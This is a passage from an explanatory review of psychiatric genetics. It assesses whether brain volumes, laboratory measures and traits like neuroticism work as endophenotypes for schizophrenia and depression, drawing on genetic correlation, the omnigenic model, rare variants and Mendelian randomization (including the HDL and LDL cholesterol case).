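Brain volume may be relevant to schizophrenia. On average, people with schizophrenia have a smaller hippocampus, amygdala and thalamus than healthy people, and a larger pallidum, a structure involved in movement. Some studies have found a smaller hippocampus in patients' unaffected relatives, as Gottesman and Gould's fifth criterion requires.

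Matoba and colleagues tested only whether brain structure is easier to map genetically. They cite a 2016 study by Franke and colleagues for its relevance to schizophrenia. That study compared a GWAS of 33,636 patients and 43,008 healthy people with GWAS of eight brain volumes in 11,840 people. None of the genetic correlations was significant. The largest, for the hippocampus, was −0.15 (95% confidence interval −0.31 to 0.01), so the study could have missed a weak relationship but not a strong one. The amygdala data were too noisy to estimate a correlation.

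Other comparisons in the same study gave similar results. Franke and colleagues took 94 variants associated with schizophrenia and tested whether the version that raises risk tends to enlarge or shrink each brain structure. Depending on the structure, between 46 and 52 of the 94 were associated with a larger volume, about what chance would produce. As a negative control, they compared hippocampal volume with thumb whorl patterns and found about as much overlap as between brain volumes and schizophrenia. They also found that the strongest known variants had effects of similar size on brain volumes and on schizophrenia. This seems to conflict with the later mixture models, but only a handful of variants for brain volume were known at the time, and the strongest few may not be typical.

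Larger samples have not produced the missing correlations. Using brain scans from 33,735 people and a bigger schizophrenia GWAS, Cheng and colleagues found a significant genetic correlation with schizophrenia for only one of the eight volumes, the pallidum (−0.10). Variants that raise the risk of schizophrenia tend, very slightly, to make the pallidum smaller, whereas patients have a larger one. The enlargement therefore probably has some other cause, such as the illness or its treatment.

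Polygenic scores have not shown a clear link either. Grama, Willcocks and colleagues (2020) write in *Polygenic risk for schizophrenia and subcortical brain anatomy in the UK Biobank* that none of the subcortical differences seen in patients had been associated with polygenic risk for schizophrenia. However, Cheng and colleagues cite a report of such an association for the hippocampus.

### Shared variants that point in different directions

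Two traits can share many genetic variants and still have a genetic correlation near zero. Suppose 1,000 variants affect both the size of the thalamus and the risk of schizophrenia. If 500 of them raise both and the other 500 raise one and lower the other, the effects cancel and the correlation is zero.

MiXeR can detect this kind of overlap by statistically sorting variants into four groups: those that affect neither trait, only the first, only the second, or both. It then estimates what proportion of the shared variants affect both traits in the same direction. Cheng and colleagues found that between 74% (nucleus accumbens) and 96% (thalamus) of the variants that influence a brain volume also influence schizophrenia, but only 42–54% of the shared variants had effects in the same direction. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in the cortex, where schizophrenia shared about 94% of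 the variants for surface area and for thickness, with about half of them acting in the same direction. *Mapping genetic convergence across brain structure, mental health, and cardiometabolic disease* (2025) also reports substantial overlap between schizophrenia and cortical thickness despite a low genetic correlation.

These percentages make the relationship look closer than it is. Schizophrenia involves so many more variants that the 1,888 it shares with the thalamus make up only about 20% of its total. Van der Meer and colleagues also warn that for psychiatric traits, the model's estimate is often indistinguishable from the largest possible overlap, so 96% may be too high. Still, some of the overlap is probably specific to the brain, since Cheng and colleagues found that only 28% of the variants for height were shared with schizophrenia.

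The finding changes the conclusion of the 2016 study in one respect. Brain structure and schizophrenia do seem to share many variants, which earlier methods could not detect. But this does not make brain size a useful endophenotype for schizophrenia. If a variant enlarges the thalamus, the chance that it also raises the risk of schizophrenia is about even, so thalamus size barely predicts a person's inherited risk. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues found that variants shared between two psychiatric disorders act in the same direction 79% of the time on average.

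Measuring smaller regions may not solve the problem. When Zhang and colleagues searched 180 cortical regions for variants linked to all six disorders, they found 12 places in the genome that also influence surface area. These affected a median of 24 regions each, and nine of the 12 enlarged some regions and shrank others. Zhang and colleagues concluded that broad measures of the cortex are unlikely to serve as endophenotypes for psychiatric disorders.

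The overlap may still help researchers find genes. Cheng and colleagues used a method that gives a variant more weight in the schizophrenia results if it also shows signs of affecting a brain volume, and vice versa. The method works even if some risk variants increase the volume and others decrease it. They identified 107 genomic regions that appear to influence both schizophrenia and at least one brain volume. In a separate East Asian sample, 73% of the leading variants that could be tested affected schizophrenia in the same direction as before, compared with 50% expected by chance. Cheng and colleagues used brain scans to supplement a large GWAS of the disorder, whereas the original strategy was to use an endophenotype in place of one.

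ADHD and depression are exceptions to the pattern of mixed directions. Grasby and colleagues found that variants associated with a larger cortex tend to be associated with a lower risk of both disorders, and with less insomnia and neuroticism. Zhang and colleagues estimated that only 24% of the variants ADHD shares with total surface area, and 38% of those depression shares with it, affect both traits in the same direction. Most of the shared variants that enlarge the cortex therefore lower the risk of the disorder.

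Depression therefore comes closest to what Gottesman and Gould had in mind, since surface area has clearly simpler genetics and some genetic relationship to the illness. But that relationship is loose, with more than a third of the shared variants going against the trend, and Grasby and colleagues found little or no evidence that surface area has a causal effect on depression or ADHD.

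## Why traits closer to the genes are still highly polygenic

Gottesman and Gould expected fewer genes to be involved as researchers moved from a diagnosis towards its biology. Brain structure does involve somewhat fewer, but thousands of common variants still influence a measure such as cortical surface area, and the Minnesota laboratory measures showed no sign of being genetically simple enough to help find genes. The reason has less to do with how close a trait is to the genes than with how many other traits the same genes affect.

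### How polygenic the disorders are

The number of genome regions linked to schizophrenia keeps growing as samples get larger. In 2022, Trubetskoy and colleagues found 342 variants, which lie in 287 regions according to *Mapping the cellular etiology of schizophrenia and complex brain phenotypes*. Huang (2025), in *Contribution of common and rare variants to schizophrenia risk*, reported 461 regions from 247,080 people of European, East Asian and South Asian ancestry. *Biological insights into schizophrenia from ancestrally diverse populations* (2026) used health records and DNA from American veterans, including many of African ancestry, and added more than 100 regions to those already known.

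Individual common variants have small effects. *Contribution of copy number variants to schizophrenia in East Asian populations* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) puts the typical odds ratio for a common variant below 1.3, and most are far below that. Geneticists often treat the risk of an illness as a continuous quantity, called liability, and assume that people above some threshold fall ill. In Huang's data, common variants together account for 23% of the variation in liability, whereas twin studies put total heritability at about 80%.

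The 461 regions probably account for only a small part of that 23%. If one person in 100 develops schizophrenia, a variant that makes up 30% of the copies in the population and raises the odds of the illness by 5% explains about 0.014% of the variance in liability, and 461 such variants would explain about 6%. The rest would come from variants too weak to pass the significance threshold.

*Mapping the genetic landscape across 14 psychiatric disorders* (2025) used the MiXeR model to estimate that about 12,000 variants account for 90% of the common-variant heritability of schizophrenia, and about 11,000 for that of bipolar disorder. A GWAS of schizophrenia would need around 12 million people for its significant results to explain that 90%. For depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), it would need around 80 million.

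Few geneticists expected numbers this large when endophenotypes became popular. Boyle, Li and Pritchard (2017), in *An expanded view of complex traits*, describe a 1999 autism study whose estimate of "perhaps ≥15" genes was strikingly high at the time.

The disorders also share much of their genetics. *Mapping the genetic landscape across 14 psychiatric disorders* combined data on 1,056,201 cases and found that five underlying factors, each a pattern of risk common to several disorders, explain on average about 66% of a disorder's genetic variance. Schizophrenia and bipolar disorder define one factor, and depression, PTSD and anxiety define another. Within each of these two groups, very few genomic regions were specific to one disorder.

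Genetic correlations fell by only 0.03 on average when the researchers removed cases based on brief questionnaires or self-reported diagnoses, along with samples originally recruited for a different disorder. This suggests that loose diagnosis, which a defender of endophenotypes could blame for some of this overlap, explains little of it on average. Diagnosis may still matter for some pairs of disorders, since the correlation between depression and PTSD has risen to 0.99 in the newest data. The researchers suggest that adding more varied samples may leave mainly the signal that psychiatric disorders share.

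### A disorder made of ten traits

A simple model shows when an endophenotype should help. Suppose liability to a disorder is the sum of ten traits, such as sensory gating, working memory and control of eye movements. The traits are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and 1,000 genetic variants of equal effect account for all the variation in each trait.

If every trait has its own variants, 10,000 variants influence the disorder, and each explains 0.1% of the variance in its trait. Liability is the sum of ten uncorrelated traits, so its variance is ten times that of any one trait. A variant's effect stays the same size, so it explains only 0.01% of the variance in liability. By the sample-size formula given earlier, a GWAS would need about 40,000 people to find the variant through the trait and 400,000 to find it through the disorder. Researchers hoped endophenotypes would provide this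 reduction in sample size.

Now suppose that the same 1,000 variants influence all ten traits, and that the direction of a variant's effect on one trait is independent of its direction on the others. Each variant still explains 0.1% of the variance in each trait, but it now affects the disorder through all ten. If its effect on each trait is +*b* or −*b*, its effect on liability is the sum of ten such terms. These partly cancel, but the square of their sum averages 10*b*². The variance in liability is also ten times that of a single trait, so the variant explains on average 0.1% of the variance in liability, and a single trait no longer has an advantage over the disorder.

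The variants differ widely around this average. About a quarter of them raise five traits and lower the other five, so they have no effect on the disorder. About two in the 1,000 shift all ten traits in the same direction. Each of those explains 1% of the disorder, and a GWAS of the disorder could find it with 4,000 people, a tenth of the number needed for any one trait.

In intermediate cases, each variant affects *k* of the ten traits and explains 10/*k* times as much of each of those traits as of the disorder.

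| Traits affected by each variant | Variants influencing the disorder | People needed using one trait | People needed using the disorder (average variant) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 40,000 | 400,000 |
| 2 | 5,000 | 40,000 | 200,000 |
| 5 | 2,000 | 40,000 | 80,000 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 |

These figures assume perfect measurement. If half the variance in the laboratory scores is noise, a study of the trait needs 80,000 people, and it has no advantage once each variant affects five traits.

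Real brain measures seem to fall between the extremes. Variants for brain volumes typically have larger effects than those for schizophrenia, but most of them also influence schizophrenia. Those that increase a brain volume are about equally likely to raise or lower schizophrenia risk, as the model assumes for shared variants.

Dividing a disorder into parts explains its polygenicity only if the parts are polygenic too. Sinnott-Armstrong, Naqvi and colleagues (2021), in *GWAS of three molecular traits highlights core genes and pathways*, make this point about endophenotypes in general. Ten traits with 20 variants each would give a disorder at most 200 variants, far fewer than 12,000.

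### The omnigenic model

Boyle and colleagues proposed a reason why so many variants might affect so many traits, starting from how widely the genetic signal is spread. If we cut the genome into windows of a million DNA letters, an estimated 71–100% of the windows contribute to the heritability of schizophrenia. Variants in DNA that is inactive in the brain contribute little or nothing. But genes active in most tissues contribute more in total than genes active mainly in the brain, because there are many more of them.

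The omnigenic model divides genes into core genes, which affect a disease directly, and peripheral genes, which affect it only by altering the activity of core genes. C4, which influences the pruning of connections between nerve cells during development, is a likely core gene for schizophrenia. Cells regulate their genes through dense networks in which any two genes are probably only a few steps apart. A variant that changes almost any gene active in the relevant cells should therefore slightly affect a core gene, and through it the disease.

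Most of the heritability can then come from peripheral genes, even though each contributes very little. Boyle and colleagues suggest that peripheral genes may outnumber core genes by 100 to 1 or more. At 100 to 1, if a typical core gene contributed 50 times as much to the variance as a typical peripheral gene, the peripheral genes would still account for two-thirds of the total.

The P300, eye tracking and schizophrenia all depend on nerve cells, so the same peripheral variants should affect all three through shared gene networks. Thousands of variants could therefore influence an endophenotype such as the P300, even if it has only a few core genes. Boyle and colleagues also predicted that two traits that depend on the same tissue but have unrelated core genes would share many variants without a consistent direction of effect. Later results for brain volumes and schizophrenia fit that prediction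 well.

*Trans Effects on Gene Expression Can Drive Omnigenic Inheritance* (Liu, Li and Pritchard, 2019) turned the idea into a quantitative model. It distinguishes two ways variants alter a gene's expression, meaning how much of its product a cell makes. Local (*cis*) variants act on a nearby gene, while distant (*trans*) variants act on a gene elsewhere in the genome, usually by first changing some other gene's product. Studies of blood, skin and fat, and of flies and yeast, attribute roughly 60–90% of the heritability of expression to distant variants, and Liu and colleagues use 70%.

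In their model, a trait depends on the expression of *M* core genes. Write γ*ⱼ* for the effect of core gene *j* on the trait, *Vⱼ* for the genetic variance in its expression, and *Cⱼₖ* for the genetic covariance between the expression of genes *j* and *k*. The genetic variance of the trait is then

Σ γ*ⱼ*² (*Vⱼ*,cis + *Vⱼ*,trans) + 2 Σ γ*ⱼ*γ*ₖ* *Cⱼₖ*,

where the second sum runs over every pair of core genes. Distant variants produce nearly all the covariance, because a local variant usually affects only one core gene.

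Suppose that a trait has 100 core genes, and that the expression of each has an effect of 1 on the trait and a genetic variance of 1, of which 0.3 comes from local variants. If the genes' expression is uncorrelated, the trait's genetic variance is 100, and local variants contribute 30% of it. If the average genetic correlation between core genes is 0.1, the 4,950 pairs add another 990, and the local share falls below 3%. Nearly all the heritability then comes from variants far from any core gene.

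How often core genes vary together in this way is uncertain. Liu and colleagues cite data in which the genetic correlation averaged 0.12 among the 10% of gene pairs with the most strongly correlated expression. Across all pairs, however, positive and negative correlations were about equally common. The 3% figure therefore holds only if core genes are unusually well coordinated, which is plausible but unproven. Even without coordination, distant variants would account for 70% of the heritability.

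### Doubts about the omnigenic model

Core genes are hard to define. Boyle and colleagues considered three definitions: genes whose state makes all other genes irrelevant to the disease, genes whose mutations have the largest effects, and genes with an understandable link to the disease. They conceded that some diseases might have no core genes. Liu and colleagues settled on genes that affect a trait without regulating another gene, but this definition excludes PCSK9, a major target of cholesterol drugs, because it works by degrading another gene's protein. *DNA-damage-associated protein co-expression network in cardiomyocytes informs on tolerance to genetic variation* suggests that genes probably lie on a graded scale rather than in two classes.

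The difficulty is worse for schizophrenia, which Liu and colleagues expect to have a very large number of core genes. If it has enough of them, the omnigenic model becomes hard to distinguish from an ordinary polygenic one.

An ordinary polygenic model fits the GWAS results equally well. R. A. Fisher showed in 1918 that many small genetic effects add up to a continuous trait, and his argument does not depend on core genes or networks. Liu and colleagues reply that Fisher's model does not predict how many variants to expect or how they act. That is a fair defence of their model's purpose, but it means that GWAS results alone cannot confirm their model. The evidence has to come from studies of gene regulation, where distant effects are so weak that a study of blood from 913 people could detect only a handful.

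The model's more extreme numbers may also be wrong. Boyle and colleagues estimated that over 100,000 variants influence height, but the later GWAS of 5.4 million people accounted for nearly all of the common-variant heritability with roughly a tenth as many. Either number is far too high for the original endophenotype strategy to work.

The outlook for endophenotypes is better if gene networks limit how far effects spread. The review *The interaction of biological network topology and mutation effects* argues that these networks consist of partly separate modules, which confine many effects to particular pathways. A trait that depended on a single module could be influenced by far fewer variants than the disorder, as in the top row of the table. But researchers would have to find such a trait, and a brain wave recorded from the scalp reflects the activity of a great many cells and pathways.

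### Molecular traits and where the simplicity is lost

Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues tested part of the omnigenic model on traits with well-understood biology. They ran GWAS of the blood levels of three substances in about 300,000 British people: urate, a waste product that the kidneys remove; IGF-1, a protein involved in growth; and testosterone.

The strongest results were easy to explain biologically. Eight of the ten genes previously linked to urate transport in the kidney lay close to a significant variant, and six of the ten strongest signals were near a urate transporter. For IGF-1, the top signals included the genes for IGF-1 itself and for the main protein that carries it in the blood. No schizophrenia GWAS has produced results this easy to interpret.

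But apart from one urate variant with a large effect, the main pathways explained only about 10% of the common-variant heritability. Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues conservatively estimated that around 10,000 variants influence each substance. So a trait can be a single molecule controlled by known genes and still involve thousands of variants. The estimate does not show that urate is as polygenic as schizophrenia, because different methods produce different counts. The study could not test whether regulatory networks carry the remaining effects, because there were no adequate data on how variants affect distant genes in the relevant cells.

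Traits close to the variant have much simpler genetics. A variant can alter the expression of a nearby gene by changing how accessible the surrounding DNA is to the proteins that switch genes on. Such local effects can be large enough to detect in a few hundred people. Liu and colleagues found that they are usually much larger than effects on distant genes.

Much of this simplicity disappears when we measure the gene's total expression, because about 70% of the heritability of expression comes from elsewhere in the genome. In the data that Liu and colleagues analysed, distant variants also accounted for 72% of the heritability of protein levels in mouse liver and 78% in human blood plasma. The genetics is therefore already complicated inside the cell. A brain signal such as the P300 depends on many genes in many types of cell, and each gene has its own local and distant variants.

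The genes with the simplest regulation may be the least informative about disease. *Transcripts with high distal heritability mediate genetic effects on complex metabolic traits* describes earlier findings that genes whose expression depends strongly on local variants explain less of the heritability of disease than other genes do. Genes near GWAS signals tend to have complex regulation. One explanation is that cells buffer important genes against changes in nearby DNA, because otherwise a single variant could easily disrupt a vital gene. If so, researchers who choose a molecular trait for its simple genetics will tend to choose one that matters less to the illness.

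### Rare variants of large effect

Some mutations do have large effects on schizophrenia risk. Copy number variants are deletions or duplications of a stretch of DNA, and those previously linked to schizophrenia have odds ratios from 4 to over 100. About 25–30% of people with the 22q11.2 deletion, which removes COMT among other genes, develop schizophrenia, compared with about 1% of the general population. Chen and colleagues combined East Asian and European samples and identified 14 regions where copy number variants were significantly associated with schizophrenia, eight of them for the first time.

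Studies of rare mutations within single genes have also linked more genes to schizophrenia. *Whole-exome sequencing analysis identifies risk genes for schizophrenia* (Chick, Holmans and colleagues, 2025) counted 12 genes that had reached significance in earlier work. *Analysis of Rare Coding Variation Identifies New Genetic Contributors to Schizophrenia* (Sealock, Dowd and colleagues, 2026) compared 87,959 patients with 150,587 other people and found 16 significant genes, plus 24 more at a looser threshold that allows about one false result in 20.

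Each known mutation, like the 15q13.3 deletion, is present in very few patients, so these discoveries do not suggest that schizophrenia resembles long QT syndrome, with a powerful mutation behind each family's illness. Natural selection helps keep such mutations rare because it acts most strongly against variants with the largest harmful effects. A rare mutation can greatly increase a carrier's risk but explain almost none of the variation in the population.

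An endophenotype would not make such mutations easy to find either. Suppose one person in 5,000 carries a damaging mutation in a certain gene, and it lowers the P300 by a full standard deviation. The mutation would explain 0.02% of the variance in the P300. By the usual formula, detecting it in an unselected sample would take about 200,000 people, or somewhat fewer at the milder threshold for testing whole genes. The Minnesota group had about 4,900. Recruiting patients helps because they are more likely to carry the mutation, but researchers can then compare them directly with healthy people, as Sealock and colleagues did, without measuring the P300.

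The known mutations also do not seem to act through one simple trait. Half of the 40 genes that Sealock and colleagues identified are also linked to developmental delay, autism or bipolar disorder. All 40 are highly active in both excitatory and inhibitory neurons, and some help regulate chromatin, the packaging of DNA that influences the expression of many other genes. A mutation in such a gene could easily alter several endophenotypes at once.

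Rare mutations are more useful than common variants for studying mechanism. Boyle and colleagues noted that they point more clearly to genes involved in connections between nerve cells, and recommended sequencing to find core genes. Huang found that genes with rare risk mutations tend to lie in regions that GWAS had linked to schizophrenia, so the two kinds of evidence partly agree. Researchers can test carriers of a known mutation for weak gating, poor eye tracking or a small P300 to learn what the gene does. The original strategy was meant to work in the other direction, using the laboratory trait to find the gene.

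## Whether an endophenotype causes the disorder or only indicates risk

A trait influenced by thousands of variants is little help in finding genes, but it could still be a target for prevention or treatment if it contributes to the disorder. However, a trait can meet Gottesman and Gould's criteria without contributing to the disorder, and changing a trait that only shares genes with the disorder would not help the patient.

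### Two models

The distinction goes back at least to *Endophenotypes in psychiatric genetics* (Walters and Owen, 2007). In *Endophenotype*, Kendler and Neale (2010) expressed it as two path models, diagrams in which each arrow represents an effect of a given strength. In the liability indicator model, the same genes affect the trait and the disorder by separate routes. In the causal intermediate model, the genes affect the trait, which in turn affects the disorder.

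Suppose some genes impair working memory and also raise the risk of schizophrenia. Whether or not the impairment helps cause the illness, the two will occur together in families, and patients' healthy siblings will have a milder form of the impairment. A trait can therefore meet all five criteria for an endophenotype whether it causes the disorder or only indicates risk. In both cases, healthy people with poor memory scores are also more likely than others to become ill.

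The effect of changing the trait depends on whether it causes the disorder or only indicates risk. Suppose a training programme raises everyone's working memory by one standard deviation. If working memory is a causal intermediate, and each standard deviation increase lowers liability to the disorder by 0.3 standard deviations, a lifetime risk of 1% falls to about 0.4%. If working memory is only an indicator, the risk stays at 1%, because the genes still affect the disorder through a separate route.

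According to Kendler and Neale, Walters and Owen would keep the word "endophenotype" for causal intermediates and call the rest biomarkers. Few researchers have followed this usage, perhaps because they seldom know which kind they are studying. They can rarely change a trait in healthy people and wait to see who falls ill. The alpha-7 trials could have provided a related test in patients, but the large trials did not report whether the drugs improved P50 gating.

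### Mixed cases

Real traits may fit neither model exactly. Some of the genetic risk may pass through the trait while the rest bypasses it. Kendler and Neale call this partial mediation and consider it more realistic than full mediation. Suppose the genes have an effect of 0.7 on the trait, the trait has an effect of 0.6 on the disorder, and the genes also have a direct effect of 0.3 on the disorder. Multiplying the effects along each path, as in the COMT example, and adding the results gives a total genetic effect on the disorder of 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.72, slightly more than the genes' effect on the trait. A trait can therefore help cause a disorder without being any more useful than the disorder for finding genes.

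The disorder can also affect the trait. Poor attention might contribute to schizophrenia, but psychosis also makes it hard to concentrate, especially during an acute episode. A trait can meet the criterion about unaffected relatives even if it is partly inherited and partly a result of being ill. In that case, the difference between patients and healthy people overstates the inherited part.

Finally, a trait and a disorder may share only some of their genes. Kendler and Neale describe a chain of biological steps that forks, with one branch leading to the trait and the other to the disorder. Variants that act before the fork influence both, while those that act after it influence only one. The genetic correlation summarises this overlap. At a correlation of 0.2, the genes for the trait account for only 4% of the genetic variance in the disorder, so measuring the trait reveals little about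 inherited risk. Most genetic correlations between brain volumes and schizophrenia are weaker than 0.2.

### How measurement error misleads

If the trait fully mediates the genes' effect on the disorder, that effect is *a* × β, where *a* is the genes' effect on the trait and β is the trait's effect on the disorder, both in standard deviations. Because β is less than 1, the genes' effect on the disorder is smaller than their effect on the trait.

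Researchers have only test scores and diagnoses, however, and both contain errors. The square root of a measure's reliability, λ, is the correlation between the measure and the true value. The genes' observed effect is therefore *a* × λ(trait) on the trait and *a* × β × λ(disorder) on the disorder. Dividing both by *a* shows that the observed effect is stronger on the trait only if

λ(trait) > β × λ(disorder).

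The manuscript version of Kendler and Neale's paper prints this inequality the wrong way round, but the derivation leaves no doubt about its direction.

Laboratory measures can easily fail this test. Kendler and Neale cite a reliability below 0.30 for some fMRI tasks, and 0.94 for diagnosis in an Irish study of families with schizophrenia, which used long interviews and hospital records. A reliability of 0.30 gives a λ of 0.55 for the scan, and 0.94 gives a λ of 0.97 for the diagnosis. If β is 0.6, the right-hand side is 0.58, which is higher than the scan's 0.55. The disorder then looks more strongly related to the genes than the brain activity does, even though all of the genetic risk passes through that activity. Cortical thickness, with a reliability above 0.95, would not have this problem.

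Errors in the diagnosis have the opposite effect. In a study of American twins, the agreement between two assessments of lifetime depression was only 0.43, while a short questionnaire on neuroticism, the tendency to feel negative emotions, had a reliability of 0.69. Even if the same genes affected both equally, their effect would appear about 27% larger on neuroticism. Researchers can correct for this by measuring both the trait and the disorder more than once.

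### Neuroticism and depression

Comparing identical twins is one way to tell the two models apart. Suppose that genes account for half of the variance in a trait, that twins share no relevant environment, and that the trait correlates at 0.4 with liability to a disorder. If the trait is purely an indicator, genes that affect both the trait and the disorder produce the whole correlation. Identical twins have the same genes, so one twin's trait also correlates at 0.4 with the other twin's liability. If the trait causes the disorder, the non-genetic half of its variance also contributes to liability, but only in the same twin, so the correlation between one twin's trait and the other's liability is only 0.2.

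Kendler, Neale and Kessler (1993) applied a more elaborate model of this kind to neuroticism and major depression in 1,733 women from twin pairs. The women answered a questionnaire, then 15 months later answered it again and were interviewed about depression in the past year. Neuroticism predicted depression over that year even in women who had reported no earlier episodes, as one would expect if neuroticism were a cause.

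Neuroticism nevertheless had no causal role in the best-fitting model. The model attributed about 70% of the correlation between neuroticism and liability to depression to shared genes, 20% to shared environmental risk factors, and 10% to depression raising neuroticism. Neuroticism was much higher than the first score predicted in women who were depressed at the second assessment, and moderately higher in women who had recovered from an episode. About 45% of the genetic liability to depression was not shared with neuroticism. This is incompatible with full mediation, under which any gene that affects depression must also affect neuroticism.

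The study included only women and used short questionnaires, and it could have missed a small causal effect. A later twin study had a similar result. According to Virginia Commonwealth University (2006), Kendler concluded that neuroticism predicts depression largely because it indicates genetic liability to depression.

More recent studies use polygenic scores instead of twins, and their results look more favourable to mediation. In *Genetic risk of major depressive disorder*, neuroticism appeared to mediate 57% of the association between a polygenic score and a clinical diagnosis of depression. *Working memory and reaction time variability mediate the relationship between polygenic risk* describes similar studies of ADHD. In one, working memory and attention accounted for the whole association between genetic risk and hyperactivity, and in others these or related measures accounted for part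 of it.

A pure indicator would also appear to mediate in these studies. A polygenic score captures only some of the relevant variants. Among people with the same level of neuroticism, those with a high score will tend to have fewer of the variants that the score misses. This weakens the score's association with depression among them, and the analysis counts the reduction as mediation. If neuroticism and depression shared all their genes and genes accounted for half of the variance in neuroticism, neuroticism would appear to mediate about 50% of the association without causing any depression. A true full mediator measured with a reliability of 0.69 would appear to mediate only about 69%. A result of 57% is therefore weak evidence for either model.

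### LDL and HDL cholesterol

Cardiologists faced the same question about cholesterol and had better ways to answer it. People with high LDL cholesterol have more heart attacks, and people with high HDL cholesterol have fewer. Either type could affect the risk of a heart attack or only indicate it.

Mendelian randomization uses inherited variants as a natural experiment. Parents pass on their variants at random, so people who inherit a variant that raises HDL resemble patients randomly assigned to a drug that raises HDL. If HDL protects the heart, people with the variant should have fewer heart attacks. The method requires three assumptions.

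1. The variant affects the trait.
2. The variant has no association with other causes of the disease, such as smoking or ancestry.
3. The variant affects the disease only through the trait.

Voight, Peloso and colleagues (2012), in *Plasma HDL cholesterol and risk of myocardial infarction*, found a suitable variant in the gene LIPG. About 2.6% of people carry it, and it raises their HDL by 0.29 standard deviations without noticeably changing LDL, blood pressure, weight or other risk factors. In the population, each standard deviation increase in HDL is associated with an odds ratio of 0.62 for heart attack. If higher HDL caused this lower risk, carriers should have an odds ratio of 0.87 (0.62 to the power of 0.29). The observed odds ratio, in 20,913 patients and 95,407 controls, was 0.99 (95% confidence interval 0.88 to 1.11).

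Voight and colleagues also combined common variants into a score for each type of cholesterol, using only variants specific to that type.

| | Odds ratio per standard deviation, from cholesterol levels | Odds ratio per standard deviation, from the genetic score |
|---|---|---|
| LDL | 1.54 (1.45–1.63) | 2.13 (1.69–2.69) |
| HDL | 0.62 (0.58–0.66) | 0.93 (0.68–1.26) |

The genetic results are consistent with a causal effect for LDL but not for HDL. The HDL interval is wide enough to allow some benefit, but not one as large as the ordinary association suggests. Individual variants help explain that association. Of 15 variants that raise HDL, six lowered the risk of heart attack, and all six also changed LDL or triglycerides, another blood fat. A researcher who used only those six would have wrongly credited HDL with the benefit.

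Drug trials are consistent with the genetic findings. Voight and colleagues note that randomised trials had already shown that lowering LDL prevents heart attacks. More recently, 2 Minute Medicine's *Inclisiran reduced major adverse cardiovascular events in topline phase 3 ORION-4 results* (2026) reports fewer cardiovascular events when patients took this lipid-lowering drug on top of standard treatment. Raising HDL has worked much less well. In a 2012 trial with almost 16,000 patients, dalcetrapib raised HDL by about a third but did not reduce cardiovascular events. Companies first developed dalcetrapib's class of drugs, CETP inhibitors, largely to raise HDL, but Buzby's *CETP inhibition may fill treatment gaps for patients with uncontrolled LDL* (2025) describes the class as a possible way to lower LDL.

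However, genetic evidence does not guarantee that a drug will work. Genetic studies strongly supported lipoprotein(a), another cholesterol-carrying particle, as a cause of heart disease. Among the ten variants that Voight and colleagues tested for LDL, the one with the largest effect on heart attacks (a 72% increase in risk) also raises lipoprotein(a). The American Heart Association's *Lp(a) HORIZON trial* (2026) reports that the drug pelacarsen lowered lipoprotein(a) by an average of 78% but did not improve cardiovascular outcomes. The trial had 8,323 patients, all of whom already had cardiovascular disease (Campbell, 2026, *Lp(a)HORIZON, Oral PCSK9s, and 2027 Lipid Trials, with Kausik Ray*).

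One possible explanation is that an inherited variant acts from conception, whereas the trial treated people whose arteries had been exposed to the particle for decades. The same difficulty would apply to any psychiatric trait that causes harm early in life, as Freedman's group has suggested for P50 gating.

### Genetic tests of brain structure and cognition

Mendelian randomization needs genetic variants with a reliable effect on the trait. Researchers have none for P50 gating or smooth pursuit, so they cannot use the method to test the best-known endophenotypes for schizophrenia. They have many for brain structure and cognitive ability, and psychiatric studies have concentrated on those traits. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) counted 34 Mendelian randomization studies of brain scans from the UK Biobank, a large British health study, in *Causal relationships involving brain imaging-derived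 phenotypes based on UKB imaging cohort*. Agreement among these studies is weaker evidence than it looks because they reuse the same scans.

*Mendelian randomization analyses support causal relationships between brain imaging-derived phenotypes and risk* (2022) tested 587 brain measures against ten disorders. Nine measures showed evidence of an effect on schizophrenia, bipolar disorder or anorexia. For instance, a one standard deviation increase in the spread of fibre directions in the forceps major, a bundle connecting the two halves of the brain, was associated with 32% lower odds of schizophrenia. *Mendelian randomization analyses uncover causal relationships between brain structural connectome and risk* (Xiao, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested 206 measures of connections between brain regions against 13 disorders and reported effects, some only suggestive, for five of them.

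Other studies have done less to rule out chance findings. *Causal Associations Between Smoking, Brain Structural Alterations and Psychiatric Disorders* screened 3,935 brain measures and reported that 84 or 85 had a causal effect on each of three disorders, at p < 0.05. If the researchers tested every measure, chance alone would produce about 197 such results per disorder.

Chou, del Re and colleagues (2026), in *Brain patterns linked to neuropsychiatric genetic risk mirror those seen in disease*, used only three global measures of the brain, which makes false positives less of a concern. Their analysis suggests that a larger total surface area protects against schizophrenia (odds ratio 0.84 per standard deviation, 95% confidence interval 0.77 to 0.91) and, with the same odds ratio, against ADHD. The ADHD result conflicts with an earlier study by Grasby and colleagues, which found little or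 no evidence of a causal effect.

Even if the schizophrenia result is right, the effect is small. Someone whose surface area is a standard deviation below average would have a lifetime risk of about 1.2% instead of 1%. An effect of this size accounts for less than 1% of the variation in liability, so most of the genetic risk cannot act through surface area.

Chou and colleagues also ran the test in reverse and found that genetic risk for schizophrenia was associated with a slightly smaller surface area and a smaller skull volume. They interpret this as a possible causal effect in both directions. But only 19 of the more than 30,000 UK Biobank participants they studied had a diagnosis of schizophrenia, too few for the illness to noticeably reduce the sample's average brain size. The risk variants more likely influence brain size by a route that does not involve the illness, which would violate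 the third assumption. If so, the apparent effect of brain size on schizophrenia may arise in the same way.

The evidence for cognitive ability has a similar weakness. *Splitting schizophrenia* (Watson, Zvrskovec and colleagues, 2026) found that genetic variants for higher IQ were associated with lower odds of schizophrenia (odds ratio 0.62), and variants for schizophrenia with lower IQ. *Causal Impacts of Psychiatric Disorders on Cognition* (2025) also reported an effect of schizophrenia on cognitive performance of −0.053 standard deviations, or about 0.8 IQ points. In the usual units, that is the effect of multiplying the odds of schizophrenia by 2.7, which would raise the lifetime risk from 1% to about 2.7%. Even if the illness lowered a person's IQ by 15 points, this increase in risk would lower the population average by only about 0.25 points. Most of the estimated effect must therefore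 come from something other than being ill.

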